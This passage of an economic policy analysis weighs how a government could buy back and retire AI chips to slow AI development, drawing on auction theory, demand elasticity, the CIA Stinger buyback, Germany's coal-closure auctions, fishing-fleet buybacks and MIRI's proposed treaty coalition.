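Collusion is a bigger worry. An owner could bribe three companies to raise their bids for its batch by $10,000 a chip. With the 10% markup, the agency would pay the owner $55 million more. The winning bidder would overpay by $50 million if the sale went ahead, but there is only a one in twenty chance of that, so its expected loss is $2.5 million. That leaves plenty of money for bribes. Kremer chose the third-highest bid partly because it forces a cheat to bribe three companies instead of one. He also suggested setting ceiling prices and letting the government make a bidder it suspects buy at its own bid.

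These defences need many independent bidders. Kremer recommended starting with medicines partly because many companies can manufacture them, and he thought the method unsuitable for markets too thin for an auction. The likely bidders for used H100s are mostly the likely sellers. If Microsoft bids on Oracle's chips this month, it may be selling its own next month. A high price would benefit both companies, so Microsoft would have a reason to bid high even without a bribe from Oracle.

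Unlike most patents, chips also have an active rental market. Anyone can look up the hourly price of an H100, so the government doesn't need an elaborate auction to learn what a common chip earns today. It still has to guess at future rents, and companies that bid their own money for a few thousand chips would reveal what they expect. Actually selling a small sample every few months would therefore be a useful check on resale quotes and rent-based calculations, even if the agency never used the rest of Kremer's scheme.

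Once a government bases its payments on rental prices, sellers have a reason to inflate them. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* models a buyout in which the payment depends on how well the invention sells, and allows for inventors who inflate their sales to get more money. A cloud company could similarly rent a few chips to a friendly customer at twice the usual price, or take some off the market to raise rents before the agency measured them. The agency would therefore have to use many contracts from many companies, preferably signed before the programme was announced.

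Kremer's method would probably fail for Google's TPUs, although they have barely had a market and so might seem to need an auction most. Google has built its software and data centres around them, so they are probably worth much more to Google than to any bidder. The bids would be low and Google would refuse the offer. Kremer counts nothing as lost when an inventor refuses to sell, because the patent system carries on as before, but a refusal by Google would leave the TPUs running and the government back to bargaining with Google directly.

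## Whether the clearing price stays low

An auction can find the lowest price at which owners will sell a government the chips it wants, but that price depends on how many it wants. Each chip the government retires makes the rest scarcer, and owners who notice this will ask for more. A large purchase could raise the price so much that the government runs out of money before it has bought enough chips.

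### What scarcity does to the price

Imagine a fixed number of identical chips that their owners rent out by the hour. When the rent goes up, customers use fewer hours. Economists measure how strongly customers react with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1, a 1% rise in rent cuts the hours customers want by about 1%, and if *e* is 0.5, it cuts them by about half a per cent. When the government retires a share *s* of the chips, the rent has to rise until customers want only the hours that are left:

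*new rent = old rent × (1 − s)^(−1/e)*

When *e* is 1, retiring 30% of the chips raises the rent by 43%, because 1 / 0.7 is 1.43. If chip prices rise by the same percentage, the government pays the higher price for every chip it buys. The table gives the government's total cost as a percentage of the whole stock's value before the purchase.

| Share retired | Rise in price, *e* = 1 | Total cost, *e* = 1 | Rise in price, *e* = 0.5 | Total cost, *e* = 0.5 |
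|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 23% | 12% |
| 30% | 43% | 43% | 104% | 61% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 300% | 200% |

Buying half of the chips costs as much as the whole stock would have cost at the earlier price when *e* is 1, and twice as much when *e* is 0.5.

The government can't save much by buying the first chips at the old price. Owners who know that it will buy 30% of chips will compare its offer with what a chip will be worth once supply has shrunk, so even the first seller will want the final price. If the government could buy slowly and in secret, paying the going price each day, the 30% would cost about 36% of the old value of the stock, instead of 43% if every seller got the final price. But a programme this large needs a vote in the legislature, so owners would hear about it well before the first purchase.

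The model can also be used to answer the earlier question of whether the remaining owners could pay for the purchase out of their gains. With *e* at 1, customers spend as much on the remaining chips as they did on the full stock. After a 30% purchase, the remaining owners have gained 30% of the stock's old value and the government has spent 43% of that value, so a levy on the whole gain would cover only 70% of the bill. With *e* at 0.5, customers spend more in total on fewer chips. The gain would cover the full cost of any purchase up to about 38% of the stock, so the owners would have good reason to propose the buyback themselves.

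### How strongly customers react

There seems to be no reliable estimate of *e* from actual chip rentals. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which forecasts how much power AI will use, assumes a value between 0.2 and 0.7. The range is taken from studies of internet services, and the paper's argument for it is that computing and electricity are a small part of what AI services are worth, so customers won't cut back much when these inputs cost more. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a value of 1.42, but from a simulation in which the price of AI output halves and users respond by giving AI longer and more complicated work.

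The effect of a buyback on owners' total rent depends on whether the true value of *e* is above or below 1. As *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) shows for computing markets, total spending rises as the price falls if *e* is above 1. A buyback raises the price, so in that case owners as a group would take in less rent than before, and the government would find them easier to satisfy. If *e* is 1.42, retiring 30% of chips raises the price by 29%.

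A company that has built AI into its product can't redesign it in a month, so *e* is probably low just after a purchase and higher a year or two later, once customers have found ways to use less computing. If so, the price would jump and later ease, and the government would be buying during the jump.

Recent rents don't settle the matter, because growth in demand hides the effect of price on its own. The world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If demand had stayed the same and *e* were 1, rents would have fallen by about 60%. Instead, the rent of an H100 rose, which means customers wanted far more computing at any given price.

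At the low end of the range, the model stops being believable when many chips are retired. If *e* is 0.2, retiring 30% of chips would multiply the rent by six, and retiring half would multiply it by 32. Many customers would run out of money or go back to ordinary processors long before the rent rose that far, so *e* can't stay constant over such a large change.

Several other assumptions affect the result. The model leaves out new chips, although makers are adding them fast. It treats all chips as interchangeable and assumes that no large owner withholds any to raise the price. It also assumes that the government leaves the chips it buys idle. A compute reserve that rented its chips to inference customers would cause much less scarcity.

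The assumption that a chip's price moves in step with its rent is only roughly right. The two-year-old H100 valued earlier at $27,800 brings in $20,300 in its first year and costs $6,300 to run. If rents rise by 43% and stay there for the chip's remaining four years, its value rises by 72%, because running costs don't change. If new chips end the shortage after one year, its value rises by only 28%. An owner's asking price therefore depends as much on how long the shortage is expected to last as on how severe it is expected to be.

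### Capping use before buying

A government could first forbid some uses of chips, such as large training runs, and buy afterwards. If the cap removes a share *k* of demand at every price, the rent after the purchase is:

*new rent = old rent × ((1 − k) / (1 − s))^(1/e)*

The cap pushes the rent down and the purchase pushes it up. For any value of *e*, the government pays less than the old market price as long as the share of demand removed by the cap (*k*) is larger than the share of supply removed by the purchase (*s*).

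*k* is plausibly about 20%. The five leading developers use 40% to 50% of the world's running chips, and OpenAI devotes about half of its share to research, including training. If the others do the same, research takes up 20% to 25% of all compute. A cap on only the largest training runs would remove less than that, since developers also run many small experiments. But people pay for chips today partly because they expect to rent them out for training in 2028, so a cap could reduce the price of a chip by more than it reduces this year's rent.

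| Share retired | Change in price, *e* = 1 | The same after a 20% cap | Change in price, *e* = 0.5 | The same after a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +11% | −11% | +23% | −21% |
| 30% | +43% | +14% | +104% | +31% |
| 50% | +100% | +60% | +300% | +156% |

A cap of this size would more than cancel the effect of a 10% purchase but not of a 30% one.

The saving comes at the owners' expense. Every chip they own loses part of its value on the day the cap begins, and most owners never sell to the government.

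Even if the cap already stops dangerous training, buying and retiring chips protects against people breaking the cap and against a later government lifting it, because retired chips can't go back to training. However, owners who expect the cap to last only until the next election will value their chips at close to the old price and wait to sell.

### When owners expect a ban

The price also falls if owners fear losing their chips for nothing. Suppose an owner has a chip worth *V* and thinks there is a probability *p* that the government will soon ban such chips without paying. Keeping the chip is then a gamble between *V* and nothing, so the owner should accept roughly:

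*asking price = (1 − p) × V*

With a 60% chance of a ban, the owner of the $27,800 H100 would sell for about $11,100. Private buyers would face the same risk, so the market price would fall as well.

The threat of a ban without compensation can offset the rise in the asking price that scarcity causes. If the government retires 30% of chips and *e* is 1, chips become 43% more valuable to anyone allowed to keep them, and a 30% chance of such a ban brings the asking price back to where it started. If *e* is 0.5, the chance has to be 51%.

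The formula treats the ban as immediate, and for chips the delay makes a large difference because they earn most of their money early. In the H100 example, $12,500 of the $27,800 comes from the first year's rent. If owners see a 60% chance of a ban one year from now, they lose only part of the remaining $15,300:

*asking price = $12,500 + 0.4 × $15,300 = $18,600*

If the ban is two years away, the asking price is $23,400. A ban that far off would barely worry the owner of an H100, though it would frighten the owner of a power station built to run for 40 years.

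Owners also have to believe the threat, and in the United States they would expect a court to order compensation for a ban. Suppose owners see a 60% chance of a ban and a 70% chance that a court would then award them full value. They would have an 18% chance of ending up with nothing, and would ask for about $22,800. The threat of a use cap is more credible, because the government could probably impose one without paying. A government that has already bought the chips it wanted also has less reason to ban the rest, and owners can anticipate this.

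Even a credible threat may be unfair. The owners bought their chips legally, and the threat hurts those with the least money most. A start-up with a loan to repay can't risk losing in court, so it may sell for even less than the formula suggests, whereas Google can afford to wait and hire lawyers.

The most practical objection is that some owners won't sell to the government. They could get more in China, where the price quoted in September 2026 was about $60,000 for an H100 with its share of the server, more than five times the $11,100 that a frightened American owner might accept. Export controls restrict such sales, but smugglers already get around them. Small owners could also hide their chips and hope the ban is later lifted. A government would therefore need its register of chips before it started talking about a ban. Even with the register, a developer that expected to lose its chips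 in a year would have a strong reason to train as much as it could before then, which would worry anyone who fears AI.

### Buying back the Stinger missiles

The CIA's attempt to recover missiles from Afghanistan shows what can happen when a buyer cannot threaten the sellers. In 1986 the agency began giving Afghan guerrillas the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, which they used to shoot down scores of Soviet helicopters and planes. Coll's *Ghost Wars*, a history of the agency's work in Afghanistan, puts the number supplied at 2,000 to 2,500, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) puts it at only about 1,000.

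After the Soviet army left in 1989, American officials worried that terrorists would use the missiles against airliners. The CIA offered Afghan commanders humanitarian supplies and reconstruction materials for them, but the commanders refused. The agency then obtained $10 million for a secret cash buyback. The missiles had cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, but by July 1993 they were selling for more than $100,000 on the black market, and other buyers were outbidding the Americans, so the agency asked for another $55 million. At $100,000 each, the initial $10 million would have bought 100 missiles, and the additional $55 million would have bought 550 more.

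In the mid-1990s the CIA paid $80,000 to $150,000 per missile, according to Coll. Pakistan's intelligence service made most of the purchases and took a commission. Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing* reports a price of $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, and $120,000 after the attacks of September 2001.

Part of the rise in Stinger prices probably came before the CIA's buyback. Arms dealers near the Afghan border told The Christian Science Monitor that Stingers had been selling for about $80,000 since the mid-1980s (*As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*). If they were right, the price was already about three times the original cost before the CIA started buying. Iran and various armed groups also wanted the missiles, and nobody could order new ones from the American manufacturer. The CIA then added a great deal of money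 to a market that was already short of missiles.

The programme partly succeeded. The CIA estimated in 1996 that about 600 Stingers were at large, and Dawn's source later put the number at just over 200. That fall overstates what the CIA bought, because some of the missiles had been lost in combat or to rival buyers. Aircraft played little part in the civil war that followed the Soviet withdrawal, and many commanders were willing to sell their missiles even though they saw them as status symbols. The guerrilla leader Ahmed Shah Massoud agreed to sell all eight of his and to look for more among his allies. The CIA also had good reason to pay a high price, since a single missile could bring down an airliner.

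In the mid-1990s, the CIA spent about as much on missiles as the rest of the American government spent on humanitarian aid to Afghanistan, and much of the money went to warlords who were destroying the country's cities. New missiles were also a problem. The Los Angeles Times noted in 1993 that several other countries were already making or developing similar ones.

### Germany's coal auctions

Germany had more control over its sellers. A law passed in July 2020 requires the country to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, paid owners of hard-coal plants and small lignite (brown coal) plants to stop early. It held seven pay-as-bid auctions, each with a maximum price per megawatt (MW) of capacity.

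The law gave owners three reasons not to wait. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a mixture of carrots and sticks. The price ceiling fell from €165,000 in the first auction to €89,000 in the last. From the fifth auction on, if too few owners came forward, the regulator would order the oldest plants to stop burning coal and pay them no compensation. From 2027, it would close all remaining plants in the same way.

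| Round | MW wanted | MW bought | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) | Average (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047–150,000 | 66,259 |
| 2 (2021) | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0–59,000 | at most 59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0–155,000 | 102,799 |
| 4 (2021) | 433 | 533 | 116,000 | 75,000–116,000 | 75,000–116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | 1,222 | about 1,015 | 107,000 | up to 107,000 | at most 107,000 |
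| 6 (2022) | 698 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 7 (2023) | 542 | about 280 | 89,000 | 45,000–85,200 | 45,000–85,200 |

The average is exact for rounds 1 and 3, and for round 6, in which only one plant won. Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant* gives that plant's price as €98, evidently leaving out the thousands. For the other rounds, the table shows the range in which the average must lie. On these figures, the government paid at most about €870 million for all seven rounds, or €81,000 per MW.

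Early prices in Germany's coal closure tenders were encouragingly low. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) reports an average price of only 40% of the ceiling. In the second round, some owners offered to stop burning coal for no payment. Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* explains that compensation would not be available after 2027, so operators bid as low as they could to avoid losing to competitors.

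The third round suggests that competition mattered more than the deadline. It took place about four months later under the same law and price ceiling, but the regulator wanted 2,481 MW and received offers for only 2,133. Owners who expected the regulator to need their capacity could ask for the maximum. Every bid won, including some at the full €155,000, and the average was at least €43,000 higher than in the previous round. Scott and colleagues think the winners of the second round had not expected a third auction.

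Electricity prices then surged in 2022, when gas became expensive and many French nuclear reactors were out of service. A coal plant could earn much more by staying open, while the auctions' price ceilings kept falling on a schedule fixed in 2020. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* (2023) reports that three of the third through sixth auctions attracted too few bids, and that the highest winning bid equalled the ceiling in all four. The threat of closure without payment was in force by then, but it was aimed at the oldest plants, so owners of newer ones could reasonably ignore it for a few years.

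The ceilings kept the price down, but the government got less capacity than it wanted at that price. It made up the difference by ordering some plants to stop burning coal without payment. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), 41 plants with about 10.7 gigawatts won payment, and the regulator ordered three others, with 1.4 gigawatts, to stop. The shortage also led the government to undo part of its purchase. By January 2023, the owners of 12 units, with 40% of the capacity bought in the first six rounds, had announced a temporary return to the market.

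Other policies helped keep bids low. The European carbon price rose from about €15 a tonne in 2018 to more than €80 in early 2022, which made coal plants less profitable, much as a use cap would do to chips. Investors were also pressing companies to get rid of coal. Some old plants were probably losing money already, and the prospect of a payment may have kept a few open longer. A chip buyback announced a year in advance could likewise keep obsolete chips plugged in.

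Germany avoided buying the worst plants first by ranking bids by price per tonne of carbon dioxide each plant had been emitting, which favoured busy plants over idle ones. But as a result, three of the country's most modern plants won in the first round, and older, dirtier plants then ran for more hours to replace them.

### Which case chips resemble

| | Stingers | German coal plants | AI chips in October 2026 |
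|---|---|---|---|
| Could the buyer force owners to give them up? | No | Yes, eventually without paying | Probably, but with payment |
| Could the buyer find them? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, in large data centres |
| Did other people want them? | Yes, and they paid more | Less each year, until 2022 | Yes, and rents are rising |
| Was there spare capacity? | Few commanders needed them | At least 20 gigawatts | Very little |
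| Did waiting cost the owner anything? | Not much | Yes, the ceiling fell | Yes, chips age quickly |

A government buying chips would have most of the advantages that Germany had over the CIA. It could find nearly all of the large owners, pass laws that bind them and cap the price. But the market for chips looks more like the market for Stingers, because chips are already in short supply. Germany began with enough power stations to supply at least 20 gigawatts more than peak demand, so the first closures had little effect on the electricity supply. Scott and colleagues warn that in a tighter system, closures raise the value of the plants that stay open and make their owners less willing to sell.

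Germany's 2022 auctions are therefore a better guide to a chip buyback now than the country's successful first round. An agency that set a low price ceiling would probably buy too few chips, and if it set a high one, most owners would bid close to it. Concentrated ownership of chips makes this more likely. *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) concludes that closure auctions don't work where a few companies own the plants. Germany didn't hold an auction for its large lignite plants, which belonged mainly to two companies, and instead agreed to pay those two €4.35 billion.

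Partly for legal reasons, Germany also offered payment before issuing unpaid orders. Its earlier decision to speed up the closure of nuclear plants had ended in settlements of more than €2.4 billion. An unpaid order was easier to defend if the owner had already turned down payment. An American court might not accept that argument, because the Fifth Amendment makes no exception for owners who refused an earlier offer.

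Frontier Economics suggests two fixes that an agency could copy. The first is to link the ceiling to market prices, so that it rises with the value of the goods. The planned futures contracts on compute could supply such a price. The second is to let owners name different prices for different closing dates. This suits coal plants better than chips, because an owner would accept a low price for a chip to be delivered in 2029, but by then the chip would be nearly worthless.

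### What 10, 30 or 50 per cent would cost

The model gives a rough cost for buying part of the present stock, on these assumptions:

- The world has 31 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for mid-2026, and no new ones arrive during the purchase.
- Each costs $27,500 before the programme begins, the middle of Barkr's resale range for an H100 in April 2026. The whole stock is then worth about $853 billion.
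- All chips are interchangeable, *e* is constant, and chip prices rise in step with rents.
- Every seller receives the final price, nobody withholds chips, and the government leaves the chips idle.
- Where there is a use cap, it removes 20% of demand and owners expect it to last.
- Where there is a threat, owners see a 50% chance of an immediate ban without compensation.
- The cost excludes administration, storage and any payment for buildings or lost business.

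| Share of stock | H100-equivalents | Cap and threat, *e* = 1 | Cap only, *e* = 1 | Neither, *e* = 1 | Neither, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 million | $38 billion | $76 billion | $95 billion | $105 billion |
| 30% | 9.3 million | $146 billion | $292 billion | $365 billion | $522 billion |
| 50% | 15.5 million | $341 billion | $682 billion | $853 billion | $1.7 trillion |

The two values of *e* give similar costs for buying a tenth of the stock, but the more pessimistic one doubles the cost of buying half. If *e* were as low as 0.2, buying a tenth would cost $144 billion and buying 30% would cost about $1.5 trillion. The column with a threat is the least realistic for the United States, because owners would expect the courts to order payment.

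The price per H100-equivalent is uncertain too. Newer chips usually provide the same computing power for less money than an H100, but their prices have risen sharply in 2026. Every cost in the table is proportional to the price per H100-equivalent, so at $20,000 each, all the costs would be 27% lower. Costs would rise again if large owners withheld chips.

If the American government bought only chips located in the United States, it would need to buy about 42% of them to acquire 30% of the world's stock, and almost 70% to acquire half.

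## How fast new chips and better algorithms undo a purchase

Buying half of the world's AI chips could cost the better part of a trillion dollars, and chipmakers could replace them within a year. If the stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year, it recovers from the purchase of a share *s* after

*time in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* at 2.5, half the stock returns in about nine months. Buying three-quarters of the chips instead of half only doubles that time.

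Estimates of *g* depend on the chips and years counted. Epoch AI estimates that growth was 2.6-fold in the latest year. One of its series, covering all the major chip designers, gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that includes the surge of 2023, when by its estimate quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. For Nvidia's chips alone, it estimates 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July 2026.

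| Growth in the stock | Time to replace 10% | Time to replace 30% | Time to replace 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year | 1.5 months | 5.1 months | 10.0 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 1.3 months | 4.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 3.3-fold a year | 1.1 months | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |

The formula assumes that a world with half as many chips also adds half as many new ones. That could happen if owners paid for new chips out of what the old ones earned. In practice, factories work through orders that customers placed long before, and a buyback doesn't cancel them. If makers deliver everything they had planned, the recovery time is ln(1 + *s*) / ln *g*. At 2.6-fold annual growth, new chips would then replace a purchased half of the stock in about five months.

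The delay also shrinks over time if chipmakers keep to their plans. On the day of the purchase, the world has as many chips as it had almost nine months earlier. A year later, it is less than three months behind where it would have been without the purchase, and after two years it is one month behind.

Buying old chips achieves especially little. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all compute even if chips never wore out. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than two years old provide about 15% of the total, so buying all of them would return the stock to its level two months earlier. Buying the biggest data centres doesn't help much either. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a government bought every site with more than half the record capacity, somebody else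 would therefore match the old record in about seven months.

### Better algorithms

AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, for example with better model designs or training data. Suppose that each year, training a model of a given ability takes a third as much compute as the year before. By the formula, better algorithms would then make up for the loss of half the chips in about seven and a half months, even if nobody made another chip. With chips also growing 2.5-fold a year, the two effects multiply and would together make up the loss in about four months.

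*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how fast algorithms improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If a government bought half of the computing power in private hands, better algorithms alone would make up for the loss in the same length of time.

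| Assumptions | Time to make up for a 50% purchase |
|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.3-fold a year, compute needs halve every 14 months | 5.8 months |
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year, compute needs halve every 8 months | 4.2 months |
| Chips grow 3.3-fold a year, compute needs halve every 5 months | 2.9 months |

The estimate of algorithmic progress in this calculation is much less certain than the estimate for chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to reproduce the algorithmic gains by testing individual inventions on small models, and could account for only a small part of them. Most of the rest seemed to come from a single change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's chatbots use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small models have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones.

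If that is right, a purchase that kept training runs small would also hold back some of the benefit of new algorithms. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The four-month figure is therefore probably too low for a purchase large enough to leave laboratories short of chips. A small purchase would probably not slow algorithmic progress.

The leading developers could also recover faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, partly because developers train for longer and partly because they use more chips. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world total, which is possible because other users still have so much of it. After a buyback, they could outbid companies that use chips to recommend videos. A purchase of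 20% of the stock might then take almost nothing from the developers it was meant to slow. These developers couldn't outgrow the world total for many years, because they would eventually be using most of the world's chips.

### How a purchase adds supply

Retiring chips raises the price of the rest, and a higher price gives manufacturers a reason to make more. Suppose a 1% rise in price leads them to increase output by *ε* per cent and private customers to cut their orders by *e* per cent. If a government buys *G* new chips a year and retires them, the price rises until extra production and lost private orders add up to *G*. For a small purchase:

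*extra chips made = G × ε / (ε + e)*

If *ε* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, a government that buys a million chips leads makers to produce about 667,000 more. Private buyers end up with about 333,000 fewer, so the government buys three chips for each one it keeps from them.

In the first year or two, *ε* is probably much lower. A summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Manufacturers can't expand either quickly. If *ε* were 0.1, they would replace only about a sixth of the purchase. New factories take even longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed more than four years to reach volume production. Much of the new supply encouraged by a 2027 buyback might therefore arrive after 2030, when the government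 would have stopped buying and could no longer keep those chips off the market.

Sellers also receive cash, which they can spend on replacements. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, an owner who sold chips to the government and spent the money on new ones a year later would get about 50% more computing power per dollar. The sale contract could forbid this, but the ban would have to cover subsidiaries and rented chips as well.

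Some owners would start buying chips before the programme began, expecting to sell them to the government. *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) models this problem for fishing fleets. A boat has few other uses, so its owner keeps fishing with it even after catches have fallen. An unexpected buyback can remove the surplus boats. But when owners expect a buyback, they count the future payment as part of the return on a new boat, so they build more boats at the start. In the model, this harms both the fish stock and the fishery's economic performance.

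The same calculation works for chips. Say a new chip costs $30,000 and a company expects it to earn rents worth $28,000 today, so the company doesn't buy it. Then the company hears that a buyback is likely, and estimates a 50% chance that the government will pay $27,500 for the chip in a year, when the remaining rents will be worth $20,000. The chance of that extra $7,500 is worth about $3,350 today at a 12% discount rate. The chip is now worth about $31,350 to the company, so the company buys it.

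Refusing to pay for chips bought after the announcement would limit this, but companies can guess from a bill or a candidate's speech that a buyback is coming. A first buyback would make another easier to predict. If the government then said it might buy again, it would be promising a minimum price to anyone who built a data centre in the meantime.

### What happened to fishing fleets

Governments have bought fishing boats for decades to reduce overcapacity. Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999) surveyed programmes in several countries in *Do Fishing Vessel Buyback Programs Work?* and concluded that buybacks alone rarely cure overcapacity for long. If catches improve after some boats leave, the remaining owners earn more and invest in better equipment. Others enter the fishery if the rules let them.

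A fishing buyback in New England shows how quickly a purchase can be undone. In the second half of the 1990s, the American government paid $24.4 million for 79 groundfish boats. Many other boats had permits but weren't using them. The General Accounting Office (2000), the congressional audit agency, reported in *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* that 62 previously inactive boats had since started catching groundfish. The net reduction was therefore 17 boats, which raises the cost per boat removed from $309,000 to about $1.4 million. The newly active boats may have caught less than the ones they replaced, so the boat count probably overstates how much fishing capacity came back.

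The close equivalent of an unused permit is a data-centre building that has power but no chips yet. Buying back installed chips creates more of these, because sellers keep their buildings and grid connections. An agency would do better to buy or suspend those connections at the same time.

A fleet's fishing power can also grow without more boats. British Columbia limited the number of salmon boats from 1969 and bought some back in the early 1970s, but many owners replaced small boats with bigger and better-equipped ones. A limit on the number of chips would fail in the same way, which is a reason to set it in H100-equivalents. Even a limit set that way would not account for better algorithms, which are like better sonar and nets. Typical estimates are that such improvements increase a boat's fishing power by around 2% to 4% a year. The compute needed to train a given model has been falling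 by about 65% a year, so a limit on equipment that worked for a fleet for a decade might work for only months for AI.

Successful fishing vessel buybacks closed the fishery to newcomers and limited the total catch. In 1998 Congress paid about $90 million to retire nine factory trawlers from the Alaskan pollock fishery. The American Fisheries Act named the vessels that could stay and let their owners divide the annual catch by contract, so no company gained by using a larger boat to catch fish before the others did. A similar chip programme would need to limit both new chips and AI training, which is the closest equivalent to the catch.

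### Harstad's case for buying coal

A limit in one country can cause growth in others, which economists call leakage. If some countries burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more. If those countries close their own mines instead, the price rises and other countries dig more. Bård Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal!*, proposed a way to stop both.

Suppose countries outside a climate coalition own ten coal deposits of a million tonnes each. The cheapest costs $10 a tonne to mine, the next $20, and so on up to $100. At a world price of $55, their owners mine the five cheapest. If the coalition closes some of its own mines and pushes the price to $75, the owners also mine the $60 and $70 deposits, offsetting two million tonnes of the coalition's cut.

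Harstad's coalition first buys the rights to the deposits closest to the dividing line, here the ones that cost $50, $60 and $70 to mine, and leaves the coal in the ground. These rights are cheap because the deposits earn little or no profit. Even if the owners expected the price to reach $80, they would ask for only $60 million for all three, while the owner of the $10 deposit would want $70 million for it alone. The coalition can then close its own mines without causing new ones to open, as long as the price stays below $80, because the remaining foreign deposits are either so cheap to mine that their owners would mine them anyway or too expensive to open.

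In the model, trade in coal deposits removes leakage completely and leads to the best outcome for all the countries together. This requires owners to sell at a price that reflects the deposit's profits, and buyers to leave the coal alone forever. It also requires that nobody can make new deposits, a condition that chips don't meet because companies can build more factories.

An AI coalition that followed Harstad's reasoning would buy the capacity most likely to start producing AI chips when their price rises, such as factories that now make phone processors. Buying old chips that earn barely more than their electricity costs prevents little future growth, even though these chips resemble the deposits nearest to being abandoned. The table compares what a coalition could buy at different stages of production.

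| Purchase | What it could prevent | How supply could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Future output of AI chip factories | Sales to private buyers | Makers expand to serve a guaranteed customer |
| Packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity | Assembly of finished AI chips | Other companies build packaging and memory plants |
| New lithography machines | Construction of advanced factories | Existing factories keep running and improve their output |
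| The right to convert other factories to AI chips | A rapid response to higher prices | Factories outside the coalition convert |

Lithography machines are the closest equivalent to a limited number of deposits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chip factories need. It reported selling 44 of them in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, roughly 1% of what the AI industry now spends in a year. But an EUV machine is worth far more than its price to a chipmaker that can't get one, so the government would face strong competing bids. ASML would also expand production if the orders were large enough, so the coalition would have to pay it to make fewer machines, or limit their number by law, instead of buying whatever it produced.

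Buying new chipmaking machines wouldn't reduce current chip production, because the machines already installed would keep running. Some years later, it would slow the growth of the whole advanced chip industry, including production for uses other than AI. The purchase would therefore suit a government that expected to need a long pause, but it wouldn't address worries about the next year.

### Countries outside the coalition

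MIRI, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty, argues that a coalition can contain countries that refuse to join because so few companies can make the chips or their parts. For example, three companies from South Korea and the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outside country could realistically produce the best AI chips. Members would not export chips or equipment to outsiders and would check who was renting their data centres.

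To encourage other countries to join, MIRI proposes offering them time on the coalition's computers for safe uses and help with the costs of monitoring, and restricting trade with those that stay out. A government that kept the chips from a buyback running could use them to provide this computing time. Countries that left would have 12 months to help neutralise their large chip clusters. In an extreme case, the coalition could seize or destroy the hardware of a project heading towards superintelligence.

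MIRI expects the stock outside the coalition to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but breakdowns would shrink it slowly. In the research cluster discussed earlier, under 1% of chips needed replacing each year. Even if 5% failed each year, more than half would still work after 13 years. Obsolete chips are less profitable than new ones, but they can still train models as large as before.

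MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but thinks a country with few chips would need many years to catch up this way. Suppose such a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents and can't get any more. To match what OpenAI's 1.74 million could do at the end of 2025, it would need algorithms about 17 times as efficient. That would take less than three years if efficiency kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, or about 11 years if it improved by only 30% a year.

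The coalition's success therefore depends on how much it can slow both research and chip production. Under MIRI's agreement, members would forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or publishing banned research anywhere in the world, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. These measures would probably slow progress elsewhere, since most leading researchers live in countries that MIRI wants as members. They would also restrict scientists far more than any chip buyback would.

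Sceptics of chip controls think chips, like oil under sanctions, tend to reach whoever will pay most, so a ban raises the price and reduces the flow without stopping it. They also expect China, if it stays outside, to build its own supply chain within a decade or so. Supporters reply that chip production is far more concentrated than oil production, and that leaving a rival with a tenth as much compute is valuable even if some chips get through.

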